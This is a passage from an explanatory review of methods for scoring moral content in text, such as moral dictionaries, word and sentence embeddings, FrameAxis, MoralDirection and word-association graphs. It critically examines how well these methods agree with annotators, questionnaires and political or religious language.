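cos(**t**, **v**) − cos(**t**, **u**) = **t** · **v** − **t** · **u** = **t** · (**v** − **u**)

because all three vectors have a length of 1. A program that asks which of two centroids is nearer, as Xie and colleagues' simplest model did, is also in effect asking on which side of a midpoint the word falls along the line between them. That may be why their model separated virtues from vices so well even though opposites lie close together.

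In *The moral foundations of cryptocurrency*, Banker, Park and Chan (2023) used the subtraction to score 959,393 tweets that mentioned Bitcoin, and concluded that the tweets were more likely to express authority, purity and loyalty than fairness and care. But the subtraction removes moral relevance along with the shared topic, so a tweet about how banks are unfair and Bitcoin is fair could score close to zero for fairness, just like a tweet that only gives the price. A low fairness score is therefore weak evidence that people who write about Bitcoin care little about fairness.

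### Which way a text leans, and how strongly

FrameAxis (Kwak, An and colleagues, 2020) gives each text two numbers for every axis. Kwak and colleagues built 1,621 axes from pairs of opposite adjectives, such as "clean" and "dirty", by subtracting one word's vector from the other's. The contribution of a word *w* to an axis, written c(*w*), is the cosine between the word's vector and the axis.

The *bias* of a text is the average contribution of its words, with n(*w*) standing for the number of times *w* occurs:

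B = Σ n(*w*) × c(*w*) / Σ n(*w*)

A positive bias means that the text leans toward the first pole. The *intensity* is the average squared distance of the contributions from a baseline B₀, which is the bias of the whole collection of texts:

I = Σ n(*w*) × (c(*w*) − B₀)² / Σ n(*w*)

Suppose the baseline is 0, one text has two words that contribute +0.4 and −0.4, and another has two words that contribute 0 each. Both texts have a bias of 0, but the first has an intensity of 0.16 and the second has an intensity of 0. Intensity therefore helps distinguish a text whose words cancel out from one whose words contribute nothing.

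Bias and intensity aren't independent, though, because the intensity equals the spread of the contributions around the text's own bias, plus (B − B₀)². A text that leans heavily toward one pole therefore gets a high intensity. A neutral text also gets a high intensity if its collection leans heavily one way, because the formula measures distance from what is normal for the collection.

In *Moral Framing and Ideological Bias of News*, Mokhberian, Abeliuk and colleagues (2020) adapted FrameAxis to moral foundations. Their axis for each foundation runs from the average vector of its vice words to the average vector of its virtue words, and a sixth axis covers general morality. Each text gets 12 numbers, a bias and an intensity for each axis.

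To test these numbers, they trained classifiers to predict which foundations human annotators had found in about 35,000 tweets. They scored the classifiers by F1, which combines the share of predicted labels that are correct with the share of correct labels that the classifier finds. The 12 FrameAxis numbers gave an average F1 of 0.773. Vectors of 768 numbers from the language model BERT gave 0.775, so the FrameAxis numbers appeared to do about as well.

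The result is less impressive than it seems. Mokhberian and colleagues compared the classifiers with a baseline that assigned labels at random, at the rate they occurred in the data. The baseline's accuracy for loyalty, 0.78, implies that only about one tweet in eight had that label. A program that never assigned the label would be right about 87% of the time, which is the accuracy both sets of features reached. The same holds for purity, at about 93%. FrameAxis improved on this strategy for authority and fairness, but only by about two percentage points each. The test also covered only whether a foundation was present, not whether the bias scores pointed to the right pole.

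Like word counts, the bias scores ignore negation, and Mokhberian and colleagues acknowledge that "This is not fair" is scored as leaning toward fairness. Negation doesn't affect the intensity score, because "fair" is far from the baseline with or without "not".

### What the seed words and the training text bring with them

Every word in a dictionary affects its DDR centroid, even if the word never occurs in the texts. Adding thousands of obscure scientific terms that the texts never use would leave a word count unchanged but pull the centroid far from the category's meaning. Adding "the" would make a word count useless but would hardly move the centroid of a long list.

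The loyalty vices that Mokhberian and colleagues used include "enemy" and "spy", but also "foreign", "immigrant" and "individual". They applied the axes to headlines from liberal and conservative news outlets, some of them about immigration. The word "immigrant" pulls a headline toward the betrayal pole whatever the headline reports. For immigration headlines, FrameAxis scores predicted the political side of the outlet with an F1 of 0.68, against 0.50 for the baseline, so they picked up a real difference between outlets. But part of that difference could come from what the outlets call people who cross a border rather than from how much they value loyalty.

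*Bad Seeds* (Antoniak and Mimno, 2021) collected seed lists from earlier research on social bias in text and found little guidance on how to choose them. Researchers often reuse lists that others made for different purposes. Antoniak and Mimno showed in three English collections that social biases in the seed words can affect the measurements, and *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers* (2021) describes this influence as potentially heavy. Moral axes use the same arithmetic, so there is no reason to expect them to avoid this problem.

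A short word list can work better than a long one. DDR's developers used the method to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. Word counts with an established emotion dictionary reached an F1 of 0.658. Embeddings trained on news raised this to 0.707 with the same dictionary, and to 0.734 with only four positive and four negative seed words, such as "great" and "horrible". The developers then drew 5.1 million pairs of smaller lists at random from the emotion dictionary. Longer lists worked better on average, but the best lists had around 30 words. How close a list's words were to each other in the embedding space predicted almost nothing about how well the list worked.

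They also tried DDR on the moral language in 3,000 tweets about donations after Hurricane Sandy. The table gives the average F1 for predicting the annotators' labels with either the full MFD or four words for each virtue and vice category.

| Embeddings trained on | Full MFD | Four seed words |
|---|---|---|
| Google News | 0.485 | 0.496 |
| Twitter | 0.421 | 0.415 |
| Wikipedia | 0.405 | 0.411 |

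Changing the embeddings affected the results far more than replacing the full dictionary with four words. Surprisingly, embeddings trained on tweets did worse on tweets than embeddings trained on news, but the Twitter embeddings also came from a different algorithm, so the training text may not be the reason. The poor results from Wikipedia embeddings are easier to explain, at least for film reviews, because Wikipedia's rules exclude personal opinions and a program can't learn how people express approval from text that contains little of it.

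All these versions beat word counts, but the sample favoured DDR, which measures closeness in embedding space. The researchers chose 2,500 of the 3,000 tweets because they lay closest to a moral category in that space, and most of the rest because they lay near the average.

Words tied to a collection's topic can also distort the scores. Kwak and colleagues found that "food" has a cosine of 0.43 with "savory" and only 0.16 with "unsavory", so each mention of food moves a restaurant review's score toward "savory", even in a complaint. They removed such topic words before scoring. Banker and colleagues report removing web addresses and punctuation, but don't mention removing the word "Bitcoin". If it stayed in, it pushed the score of nearly every tweet in the same direction, and some of the writers' apparent moral outlook could come from that word's position in the embedding.

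### Asking people what comes to mind

Word embeddings are trained on written text. *Moral Association Graph* (Ramezani and Xu, 2024) instead starts from a word game in which participants see a word and respond with the first words that come to mind. The data come from a project that collected about 100 responses to each of more than 12,000 English words, with similar collections for Dutch and Rioplatense Spanish, the variety spoken in Argentina and Uruguay.

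The Moral Association Graph (MAG) gives a word this score:

MAG(*w*) = responses to *w* that are in the moral dictionary / all responses to *w*

The dictionary is a list of 1,705 words from MFD 2.0. If 30 of 100 responses to "cigarette" were on the list, its score would be 0.30. "Cigarette" doesn't need to be on the list, because people respond to it with words such as "bad", "killer" and "gross". They also say "health", which counts as a moral word too, so "vegetable" might gain some moral relevance the same way. The score measures only relevance, so a word that made everyone think of kindness would score as high as one that made everyone think of murder.

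Ramezani and Xu scored Reddit posts, tweets and short rules of thumb about social behaviour by averaging the scores of the words in each text. They compared the results with human labels of moral relevance. The table gives rank correlations, so 1 would mean that the scores and the labels put the texts in exactly the same order.

| Method | Reddit posts | Tweets | Rules of thumb |
|---|---|---|---|
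| MAG | 0.475 | 0.276 | 0.244 |
| Word2vec embeddings | 0.522 | 0.266 | 0.237 |
| BERT sentence embeddings | 0.329 | 0.138 | 0.066 |
| GPT-4 | 0.375 | 0.209 | 0.187 |
| Associations with emotion words | 0.256 | 0.105 | 0.067 |

The word2vec method, which uses the MFD as its seed list, is slightly behind MAG on two collections and clearly ahead on the third. GPT-4, now an old model, was at a disadvantage because scoring words one at a time makes no use of its ability to read a sentence.

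The last row comes from a version of MAG that counts emotion words instead of moral ones. It did much worse, which is some evidence that MAG doesn't merely detect emotional language. However, the emotion list is shorter, with only 626 words, which weakens this evidence because a shorter list will miss more.

For single words, Ramezani and Xu used the weights of the eMFD as the standard. MAG did better than word2vec on all five foundations.

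| Foundation | MAG | Word2vec |
|---|---|---|
| Care | 0.291 | 0.28 |
| Fairness | 0.232 | 0.193 |
| Loyalty | 0.212 | −0.121 |
| Authority | 0.301 | 0.192 |
| Sanctity | 0.246 | 0.222 |

These correlations are all low, and the negative one for loyalty means that embeddings tended slightly to rank the words in reverse order. Flaws in the eMFD may partly explain the low correlations, since it gives high care weights to "pocket" and "drivers". MAG also matched the strength of people's moral views in the World Values Survey, an international opinion survey on issues such as abortion, more closely than every other method except GPT-4. Here too, Ramezani and Xu removed the sign from the survey answers, so strong approval and strong condemnation counted equally.

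Word embeddings and word association data connect "cigarette" with different kinds of words. Word2vec gives "cigs", "marlboros" and "smokers", along with several misspellings of "cigarette". To find comparable words in the association data, Ramezani and Xu linked responses from the same participant and ran a random walk through the resulting network, starting from the moral words. This gave "cancer", "unhealthy", "stink" and "killer". The embedding finds words that could replace "cigarette" in a sentence, while the associations include reasons someone might object to smoking.

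Ramezani et al. (2026) also use association data, to reconstruct how concepts gained or lost moral significance over time. In *Comparing Moral Values in Western English-speaking societies and LLMs with Word Associations*, Xiang, Liu and colleagues (2025) start with moral values for a set of seed words and spread them through the association network, so that a word can acquire a value from words several steps away. They do this for associations from humans and from language models, and find systematic differences between the two. Spreading values this way raises the problem of opposites again, because someone who sees "honest" may well answer "dishonest", and a link between two words doesn't show whether they should have the same value.

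## Is there a single direction for right and wrong in sentence embeddings?

A sentence embedding gives each phrase its own vector, so it can place "killing time" far from "killing people". Starting in 2019, researchers at the Technical University of Darmstadt used sentence embeddings to look for a moral direction, a single line on which any phrase falls somewhere between wrong and right. The language models they used are now old, so their results are not a guide to current systems, but later studies of morality in embeddings still build on them.

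### Comparing a question with its answers

The first attempt turned each action into a question. To score "kill people", Jentzsch, Schramowski and colleagues (2019), in *The Moral Choice Machine*, compared the vector for "Should I kill people?" with the vectors for two possible answers, "Yes, you should" and "No, you should not". If **u** is the question, **a** the yes and **b** the no, then

score(**u**) = cos(**a**, **u**) − cos(**b**, **u**)

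If the cosines were 0.52 for the yes and 0.60 for the no, for example, the score would be −0.08, which counts against killing people. The program repeats this with other templates, such as "Is it okay to …?" and "Is it polite to …?", and averages the results. According to the project page for *The Moral Choice Machine*, the scores were negative for killing living beings but not for killing time, and positive for eating but not for eating dirt.

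This is the same subtraction as with virtue and vice centroids, except that the two poles are sentences. The program only checks which answer's vector is nearer to the question's. Every input must be phrased as a question, so the program can't score a sentence from a novel unless the sentence is first reworded.

The Darmstadt researchers had also ranked verbs by how closely each was associated with positive rather than negative words. *BERT has a Moral Compass* (2019) reports that the question scores correlated with this ranking at 0.73 for the Universal Sentence Encoder, the model behind the original machine, and 0.88 for Sentence-BERT, a version of the language model BERT adapted to produce sentence vectors. Both correlations are between two measures made from embeddings, so they don't show how well either measure agrees with people.

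### From two answers to one line

Schramowski, Turan and colleagues (2021), in *Large Pre-trained Language Models Contain Human-like Biases*, looked for the moral direction directly, without using the answers. They took the idea from Bolukbasi's gender direction, which relies on pairs of words such as "he" and "she". Because a verb like "steal" has no obvious moral partner, they used a set of verbs instead of pairs. Their method, MoralDirection, has five steps.

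1. Take 64 verbs. Of these, 24 are favourable, such as "thank", "volunteer" and "cuddle", and 24 are unfavourable, such as "murder", "bully" and "pollute". The other 16 include "eat", "go", "help" and "lie".
2. Put each verb into ten question templates, which gives "Should I lie?", "Is it polite to lie?" and so on.
3. Convert each question into a vector with Sentence-BERT, and average the ten vectors for each verb.
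4. Run a principal component analysis on the 64 averages. The first component, the line along which they vary most, becomes the moral direction **m**, a vector of length 1.
5. Score any phrase by projecting its vector **u** onto that line, so that score(**u**) = **u** · **m**. Then divide by the largest absolute score, which belongs to "kill people", to get a scale from −1 (wrong) to 1 (right).

Here is the fourth step with four verbs and invented vectors of two numbers, measured from the average of the four.

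| Verb | Vector |
|---|---|
| thank | (3, 1) |
| help | (3, −1) |
| steal | (−3, 1) |
| kill | (−3, −1) |

The squares of the first numbers add up to 36 and those of the second numbers to 4. The first component therefore runs along the first number and accounts for 36/40, or 90%, of the variance. A new phrase at (−2, 4) scores −2, or −0.67 after dividing by 3. Its second number has no effect on the score.

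Principal component analysis finds the direction that most distinguishes the verbs, but not what that direction means or which end is good. For "whisper", "murmur", "shout" and "scream", the first component would probably be loudness. The result therefore depends heavily on who chose the verbs and how.

### How much the choice of verbs decides

Schramowski and colleagues chose most of their verbs from the extremes of the earlier work, which had supplied lists of 100 "dos" and 100 "don'ts", and added neutral verbs. The input therefore already contained a contrast between favourable and unfavourable verbs, so it is unsurprising that the first principal component reflected it.

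They tested this by repeating the whole procedure three times, each time with 64 verbs drawn at random from the 1,000 most common English verbs. The table gives each first component's share of the variance and the correlation between its scores and people's answers to moral questions.

| Verbs | Share of variance | Correlation with people |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen | 25.64% | 0.78 |
| Random set 1 | 14.59% | 0.64 |
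| Random set 2 | 15.48% | 0.60 |
| Random set 3 | 14.11% | −0.01 |

The top direction explains 25.64% of the variance among the chosen verbs. This is the largest share of any single direction but not a majority, although the article calls it one. About three quarters of the variance lies in other directions. For random verbs, the top direction explained 14.73% on average, so one direction would explain about a seventh of the variance even if the verbs had not been chosen for their moral content.

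The first two random sets consisted mostly of verbs like "draft", "fold" and "import", yet their main direction of variation still correlated somewhat with what people approve of. This is evidence that the embeddings contain a strong favourable–unfavourable contrast that the researchers didn't simply put there. But the third set showed no such correlation, although it included "kill", "suffer" and "relax". Three draws are too few to tell how often random verbs reveal the contrast. On this evidence, a researcher who wants to recover it reliably should start with verbs that somebody has already sorted.

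As a second check, Schramowski and colleagues repeated the analysis with other verbs from the lists of dos and don'ts, and the first components of the two analyses had a correlation of 0.92. This shows that the result doesn't depend on a few particular verbs. The check is weaker than the correlation suggests, however, because both sets of verbs came from the same ranking, and any fault in the ranking would affect both.

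The result also depended on the model. With the Universal Sentence Encoder, the first component accounted for only 12.11% of the variance and the second for 7.86%, and the researchers could not find one clear direction.

### Comparing the scores with people's answers

The human answers came from 29 students in Darmstadt and, later, 234 people in ten countries recruited through a crowdsourcing site. Both groups answered the same 117 yes-or-no questions, such as "Should I kill time?" The human score for an action is the share of yes answers minus the share of no answers. MoralDirection's scores correlated with the human scores at 0.78 for the students and 0.79 for the online group.

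The published table of examples contains clear successes and clear failures.

| Action | MoralDirection | Students | Online group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Killing people | −1.0 | −1.0 | −0.8 |
| Killing time | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Helping | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Helping a thief | −0.2 | −0.7 | −0.6 |
| Helping old people | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Eating humans | −0.7 | −1.0 | −0.7 |
| Eating meat | −0.6 | 0.0 | 0.8 |
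| Having savings | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Having a gun to defend myself | −0.7 | −0.7 | 0.0 |

"Killing time" is the best of the successes, because it is the kind of phrase that a moral dictionary scores wrongly. "Eating meat" is a strange failure, since its score of −0.6 is almost as bad as the score for eating humans. That score matches neither the students, who were evenly divided, nor the online group, who mostly said yes, though no score could have matched both. "Helping old people" scores lower than "helping", perhaps because the word "old" has unfavourable associations.

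Both groups of people gave nine actions in the published table scores of at least 0.7. MoralDirection's scores for these nine ranged from 0.1 (eating, helping old people) to 0.8 (greeting). Schramowski and colleagues say that scores within the good actions and within the bad ones are hard to predict. The correlation of nearly 0.8 must therefore come much more from separating good actions from bad ones than from ordering the actions correctly within each group.

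People's answers are also an imperfect standard. All the students thought one should have savings, but that is more a matter of prudence than virtue. The score of −0.8 for "Should I kill people?" means that about one in ten online participants answered yes, probably through careless clicking.

The researchers also tested MoralDirection on pairs of sentences that differ in a few words, such as one about shooting at a paper target and one about shooting at a person standing 100 feet away. It gave the better action the higher score in 84.16% of 966 pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Comparing two versions of a sentence is easier than scoring one, because whatever the versions share affects both scores. A program can rank a pair correctly even if both scores are on the wrong side of zero.

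Another experiment used MoralDirection to filter the output of GPT-2, an early text generator, by removing possible next words that would push the text below a chosen score. With the strictest filter, GPT-2 completed "I'm 99 percent sure it was someone being an" with "angel in my life". Among prompts that were already toxic, the share that led to at least one toxic continuation fell from 71% to 31%. An automatic tool that looks for rude or disrespectful comments judged the continuations, so this drop is evidence about offensive language more than about right and wrong.

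Researchers can also ask a model for moral judgments directly, instead of reading a direction out of its embeddings. Schramowski and colleagues gave GPT-3 two of their questions with answers, then asked it the rest, and its yes-or-no replies matched the majority of people 86.48% of the time. A mistake on the BERT line, such as the one about meat, is therefore weak evidence of what a newer model would reply.

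### The same line in five languages

Hämmerl, Deiseroth and colleagues (2022) repeated the procedure in English, Arabic, Czech, German and Mandarin Chinese in *Speaking Multiple Languages Affects the Moral Bias of Language Models*. They machine-translated the verbs and questions and compared the scores with the online group's answers. They tested two multilingual models, mBERT and XLM-R, and a separate model for each language.

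The first sentence vectors were averages of the vectors for the words and word fragments in each sentence. Further training of XLM-R and the single-language models on pairs of sentences changed the correlations completely.

| Embeddings | English | Arabic | Czech | German | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mBERT, averaged | 0.65 | −0.10 | 0.12 | −0.18 | 0.62 |
| XLM-R, averaged | −0.30 | −0.07 | −0.03 | −0.14 | 0.10 |
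| Single-language, averaged | −0.13 | 0.46 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| XLM-R, sentence-trained | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| Single-language, sentence-trained | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.80 |

Without the extra training, most of the results are close to random. That training used MultiNLI, a collection of 433,000 sentence pairs with no moral labels. People had marked whether one sentence in each pair follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither. Hämmerl and colleagues conclude that the method needs vectors that represent the meaning of a whole sentence. The contradictions may also have helped, because they train a model to separate opposites, which embeddings trained only on context do badly. If so, the moral direction depends partly on human labels, even though those labels aren't about morality.

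The high correlations in all five languages are not evidence about cultural differences, because every language was compared with the same human answers, and the online study had no group of Arabic or Czech speakers. The correlation of 0.77 for Arabic means that the scores for the Arabic sentences were similar to an international group's answers to the English ones. Training can also remove differences between languages. In an existing version of XLM-R that its developers had trained on translated sentence pairs, scores in different languages correlated with each other at 0.96 to 0.98, more closely than the scores in any language correlated with the human answers.

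Hämmerl and colleagues looked for errors in the scores by comparing English film and television subtitles with their German or Czech translations. For each comparison of models, they read the 500 pairs whose scores differed most, so their analysis doesn't show how common errors are. Many errors came from single words. The English model gave "Traitors like you!" a score of 0.19, apparently because "like you" sounds friendly, while the German model gave the translation −0.56. XLM-R gave the German for "Pure poison" 0.65, probably because the German word for poison is "Gift". It also scored Czech sentences containing the word for "generous" as bad and those containing the word for "crowbar" as very good, for no apparent reason.

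Negation was still a problem, even though these vectors represent whole sentences. When the researchers scored the statements of the moral foundations questionnaire, they removed words such as "not" and "never" and reversed the sign of the result. Some other statements still got the wrong sign, often because they condemned something in strongly negative words, so the researchers rephrased those too. Like Haidt's replacement of "respect", the rephrasing was reasonable but came after they had seen the scores.

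Even so, none of the models reproduced the average pattern of answers from the United States, Germany, the Czech Republic or China. An exact match was not to be expected, because the human samples were not representative and answers often varied more within a country than between countries. But the models also had trouble with "It is better to do good than to do bad," a statement that the questionnaire includes only to catch inattentive people. The models' scores for it ranged from −0.55 to slightly positive.

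The questionnaire may have been the wrong test for a moral direction. Its first half asks how relevant certain considerations are to a person's moral judgments, such as whether someone suffered emotionally. Hämmerl and colleagues turned this into "Someone suffered emotionally", scored it, and reversed the sign, so a very negative score counted as strong concern for care. This treats moral valence as moral relevance, but a person can think suffering is terrible and still give more weight to loyalty when deciding what is right.

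### One axis or several?

Schramowski and colleagues found that the second and third components had almost no correlation with people's answers (0.03 and −0.01), and concluded that the first component alone was the moral direction. But each human score was a single number between no and yes, so the test could only detect the one dimension that the questions measured. People say no to both cruelty and cheating, for example, so a second component that separated the two would have shown no correlation with their answers, however much moral information it contained.

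A single direction can also combine several concerns unnoticed. In *Do Large GPT Models Discover Moral Dimensions in Language Representations?*, Fitz (2023) built a fairness direction for sentence embeddings based on GPT-3.5 by adding up five differences between opposite sentences. One difference was "it was beneficial" minus "it was harmful", and another was "it was joyous" minus "it was sad". A harmful act that everyone enjoyed could therefore score about zero on this direction. A direct test is needed to determine whether the other moral directions also partly measure pleasantness.

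Fitz reports that fair and unfair sentences formed two separate regions, joined at most by one cluster of ambiguous cases. The procedure favoured this result because it sorted the sentences by their position on the fairness line before grouping them, so sentences from opposite ends could never share a group. The collection also contained equal numbers of sentences that people had judged fair and unfair, which would tend to leave few in the middle.

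*Morality is Non-Binary* (2024) tested whether embeddings separate the moral foundations from each other. It compared three versions of a sentence embedding: a ready-made one, one trained further on tweets without their labels, and one trained on the same tweets with labels for the ten virtue and vice categories. Training with labels moved the vectors of tweets with the same label closer together and those of tweets with different labels further apart. The paper then grouped the words of MFD 2.0 into clusters by their vectors and measured purity, the share of words that carry the most common label in their cluster.

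| Embedding | Best number of clusters | Purity with ten clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Ready-made | 2 | 0.56 |
| Trained on tweets without labels | 15 | 0.45 |
| Trained on tweets with labels | 9 | 0.71 |

The paper concludes that human labels are essential for separating the moral elements, and that the ready-made embedding's two clusters fit the earlier finding of a line from dos to don'ts. The first conclusion is a little too strong, because the ready-made embedding already contained a fair amount of information about which foundation a word belongs to. Its purity of 0.56 is well above what random clusters would give with ten categories. Adding labels did make the separation much clearer, whereas adding more text without labels made it worse.

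The evidence for two clusters is weak. The researchers chose the number of clusters using a score that runs from −1 to 1 and measures how well separated the clusters are. For the ready-made embedding, the score was almost the same with two clusters (0.07) as with ten (0.06), and two was the smallest number they tried. The purity score also doesn't show that one cluster held the virtues and the other the vices.

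Training the embedding with labels did not remove the influence of topic. Tweets about care were unusually close to tweets about purity, partly because both often mentioned God, especially after Hurricane Sandy. Tweets about betrayal were close to tweets about subversion, and both often contained "Obama" and "protest".

The nine clusters also don't show how many moral concerns there are, because the training arranged the vectors to match the annotators' choices among ten categories. Labels based on Curry's seven domains would presumably have produced closer to seven clusters.

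## How well do the scores match annotators, questionnaires and behaviour?

Researchers have compared moral scores with speakers' politics, answers to moral questionnaires, readers' labels, and later behaviour. A score can do well on one comparison and badly on another. For instance, trained classifiers reproduce readers' labels fairly well, but counts of moral words predict very little about the writer's moral concerns.

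### Liberal and conservative sermons

Moral Foundations Theory predicts that liberals rely mostly on care and fairness, while conservatives draw on all five foundations. To test this in 2009, Graham and colleagues counted MFD words in 69 Unitarian and 34 Southern Baptist sermons, choosing these denominations as the liberal and conservative extremes among the major ones. They had first tried party convention speeches, but these contained so many policy proposals and appeals to the political centre that word counts were of little use.

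The table shows how often each group used words from each foundation. The effect size *d* is the difference between the groups divided by the typical spread within a group, and is positive if the difference fits the prediction. The last two columns show how raters judged the most influential words in context, from −1 (rejects the foundation) to +1 (supports it).

| Foundation | Unitarian words | Baptist words | *d* for words | Unitarian rating | Baptist rating |
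|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 0.44% | 0.26% | 0.56 | 0.54 | −0.36 |
| Fairness | 0.22% | 0.10% | 0.65 | 0.94 | 0.33 |
| Loyalty | 0.52% | 0.22% | −1.27 | 0.26 | 0.44 |
| Authority | 0.46% | 0.98% | 0.81 | 0.22 | 0.78 |
| Sanctity | 0.25% | 0.64% | 0.99 | 0.54 | 0.74 |

The word counts for loyalty contradicted the prediction, because Unitarians said "community", "group", "individual" and "nation" more often. The researchers therefore had raters judge all 3,281 uses of the 23 words and stems that contributed most to the differences between the groups, without telling them which church a passage came from. Unitarians often used "individual" to praise independence. In the ratings, all five differences fit the prediction.

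But the ratings for care depend on only two entries, "war" and "violen*". Most of the 78 Unitarian uses of "war" were about the war in Iraq, while the 18 Baptist uses tended to describe a war between heaven and hell. A preacher who urges his congregation to fight Satan may get a low rating for care, but that rating tells us little about how he feels about suffering. The ratings for sanctity have a similar problem. The entries were "holy", "sin", "sins" and "sinner*", and a Baptist preacher will use those words whatever his politics. The churches differ in theology as well as politics, and the comparison can't separate the effects of each.

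Frimer (2019), in *Do liberals and conservatives use different moral languages?*, repeated the comparison with religious texts in two large studies and extended it to politics, the media and organizations in six more. The average replication rate was 30%, and the effects were on average 38 times smaller than in the sermons. In the pooled data, conservatives used more sanctity words (a correlation of 0.14) and authority words (0.05) but fewer loyalty words (−0.08), with no clear difference for care (0.00) or fairness (−0.03). The sanctity difference in the sermons corresponds to a correlation of a little over 0.4. The loyalty result goes against the prediction, as the raw counts in the sermons did.

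It is hard to say whether the dictionaries or the prediction failed here. If liberals and conservatives use moral words about equally often, the prediction was wrong and a good dictionary should find no difference. Wang and Inbar describe stronger evidence against the dictionaries in their work on the moral language of political elites, where the link between ideology and moral language depended on which dictionary the researchers used. Two lists that measure the same foundation should give the same answer about which group cares more about it. Wang and Inbar add that word counts become unreliable when the listed words are uncommon, because the result then depends heavily on exactly which words are listed.

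### Facebook posts and moral questionnaires

In *Moral concerns are differentially observable in language*, Kennedy, Atari and colleagues (2021) compared 2,691 people's Facebook posts with their answers to the moral foundations questionnaire. Participants gave access to an average of about 40 posts each, totalling about 1,158 words per person. The researchers converted the posts into numbers using several methods, including word counts, DDR and BERT embeddings. For each method, they fitted a regression on some participants and used it to predict the others' questionnaire scores.

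The table gives the percentage of the variation in those scores that the predictions explained. Zero means the predictions from the posts were no more accurate than guessing the average for everyone, and a negative figure means they were less accurate.

| Foundation | MFD counts | MFD 2.0 counts | DDR with MFD | DDR with MFD 2.0 | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 1.0 | 2.7 | 4.8 | 3.0 | 8.8 |
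| Fairness | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 | −0.3 | 3.2 |
| Loyalty | 1.3 | 2.8 | 4.9 | 6.1 | 11.7 |
| Authority | 1.6 | 4.8 | 7.2 | 8.0 | 18.8 |
| Sanctity | 2.2 | 10.0 | 8.2 | 10.1 | 20.9 |

The original MFD explained almost none of the variance in questionnaire scores. The longer list and DDR explained more for most foundations, but someone who writes a lot about fairness is hardly more likely to report strong concern for it. BERT did best on every foundation. It explained 20.9% of the variance for sanctity, a correlation of about 0.46, which is respectable for predicting a person's values from 40 posts.

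However, the BERT regression could use anything in the 768 numbers that correlated with the questionnaire answers, including what people post about, so the BERT column doesn't measure moral language. Of the 488 participants whose religion the researchers knew, 390 were Christian, and someone who often posts about church probably cares more than average about sanctity, even if the posts only give service times. Ordinary word categories from the standard LIWC dictionary, such as pronouns and emotion words, explained 16.8% for sanctity, more than either moral dictionary did.

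The questionnaire may account for some of the differences between foundations, because noisier scores are harder to predict. Its fairness items agreed with each other least (a reliability of 0.64) and its sanctity items most (0.87), with the other three foundations in between, in the same order as in the BERT column. But noise can't explain all of the differences. Dividing each BERT figure by the questionnaire's reliability, a standard correction, still gives about 5% for fairness and 24% for sanctity.

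People also rarely write about morality. PsyPost's *Everyday talk contains less moral content than assumed, study finds* describes research that found moral content in 3.9% of recorded snippets of conversation and 2.2% of Facebook posts. Participants guessed that the figure for everyday talk was 21.5%. At the Facebook rate, 40 posts would contain less than one moral post on average, so a moral dictionary would have very little to count. Rarity doesn't explain the poor result for fairness, though, because fairness made up nearly half of the moral content.

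In an earlier analysis of nearly the same group, *The Relationship between Moral Concerns and Language* (Kennedy, Atari and colleagues, 2020) looked at virtue and vice words separately. People who used more virtue words tended to report more concern for care and sanctity, while people who used more vice words tended to report less concern for authority. Adding the two kinds of words together to measure moral concern may therefore cancel out part of the effect.

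### How much do annotators agree?

Most tests compare a program's scores with labels from people who read the same texts. The Moral Foundations Twitter Corpus contains 35,108 tweets on seven topics, including the Baltimore protests and the 2016 presidential election. It had twenty-three trained annotators, and according to *Learning Moral Diversity* (2026) each labeled about a seventh of the tweets. At least three people read each tweet and marked the virtues and vices they found, or marked it as non-moral. *The Moral Foundations Reddit Corpus* (2022) presents a similar collection of about 16,000 comments, with labels that split fairness into equality and proportionality.

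Annotators can agree simply because a label is rare. Suppose two people each mark 5 of 100 tweets as being about sanctity, and only 2 of the tweets are the same. They disagree about 6 tweets and agree about the other 94, so their raw agreement is 94%. But if they had each marked 5 tweets at random, they would have agreed about 90.5% of the time (0.05² + 0.95²). Kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

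Here κ is (0.94 − 0.905) / 0.095, or 0.37, which researchers conventionally call "fair". When labels are rare, many prefer a variant called PABAK (prevalence-adjusted and bias-adjusted kappa). For a yes-or-no label, PABAK is twice the observed agreement minus 1. Here that is 2 × 0.94 − 1, or 0.88, which is called "almost perfect".

The same two annotators can therefore look mediocre by kappa and excellent by PABAK. PABAK is high here because they agree that most tweets are not about sanctity, although both marked only 2 of the 8 tweets that either marked. *The Moral Foundations Reddit Corpus* reports both statistics and explains that most of its kappas are low because moral labels are rare. *Acquiring Background Knowledge to Improve Moral Value Prediction* (2017) reports PABAK for 4,191 tweets about Hurricane Sandy, with values from moderate to almost perfect. Those values don't show how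 often the annotators found the same moral content.

*Learning Moral Diversity* uses Krippendorff's alpha, another chance-corrected measure, which also works when each person labels only some of the texts. It finds low to moderate agreement for the Twitter corpus, with the lowest values for authority, loyalty and sanctity. These were also the three concerns that Facebook posts predicted best, so people who hold a concern can write differently from others even when annotators often disagree about whether single tweets express it.

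Some reported agreement figures are higher, but they may not come from independent judgments. For the Portuguese part of their collection, Trager and colleagues report kappas above 0.6 for every category and above 0.8 for four of them. The two annotators had discussed their disagreements before the final count, which raised the scores. The English, Italian and Persian parts had only one annotator each, so agreement can't be measured for them.

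Annotators seem to agree more about what a text says than about whether to approve. *That is Unacceptable* (2025), a study of "canceling" (the public shunning of people for alleged offences), reports an average alpha of 0.501 for stance and only 0.222 for acceptability. This is encouraging for measuring moral valence, which concerns how a text presents something. But annotators who find a text's position outrageous may have trouble separating what it says from their own judgement of it.

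### What does accuracy mean when annotators disagree?

Researchers usually test a program against a single label combined from several annotators' labels, and the rule for combining them affects the program's score. Suppose three annotators each have a 30% chance, independently, of marking a certain kind of tweet as being about care. A program that always gives these tweets that label would be right 66% of the time if one annotator's vote is enough, 22% if a majority must agree, and 3% if all three must.

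Studies use different rules for combining annotators' labels. *Measuring Moral Dimensions in Social Media with Mformer* counts a foundation as present if at least one annotator marked it, on the grounds that moral intuitions are subjective. The Reddit corpus requires half of the annotators to agree. Ramezani and Xu kept only tweets that every annotator called non-moral or that none did, which left 12,410 of more than 30,000. Their scores' correlations with the labels were at most 0.28 for tweets. Because these correlations came from the clearest cases, a test on all the tweets would probably have given lower ones.

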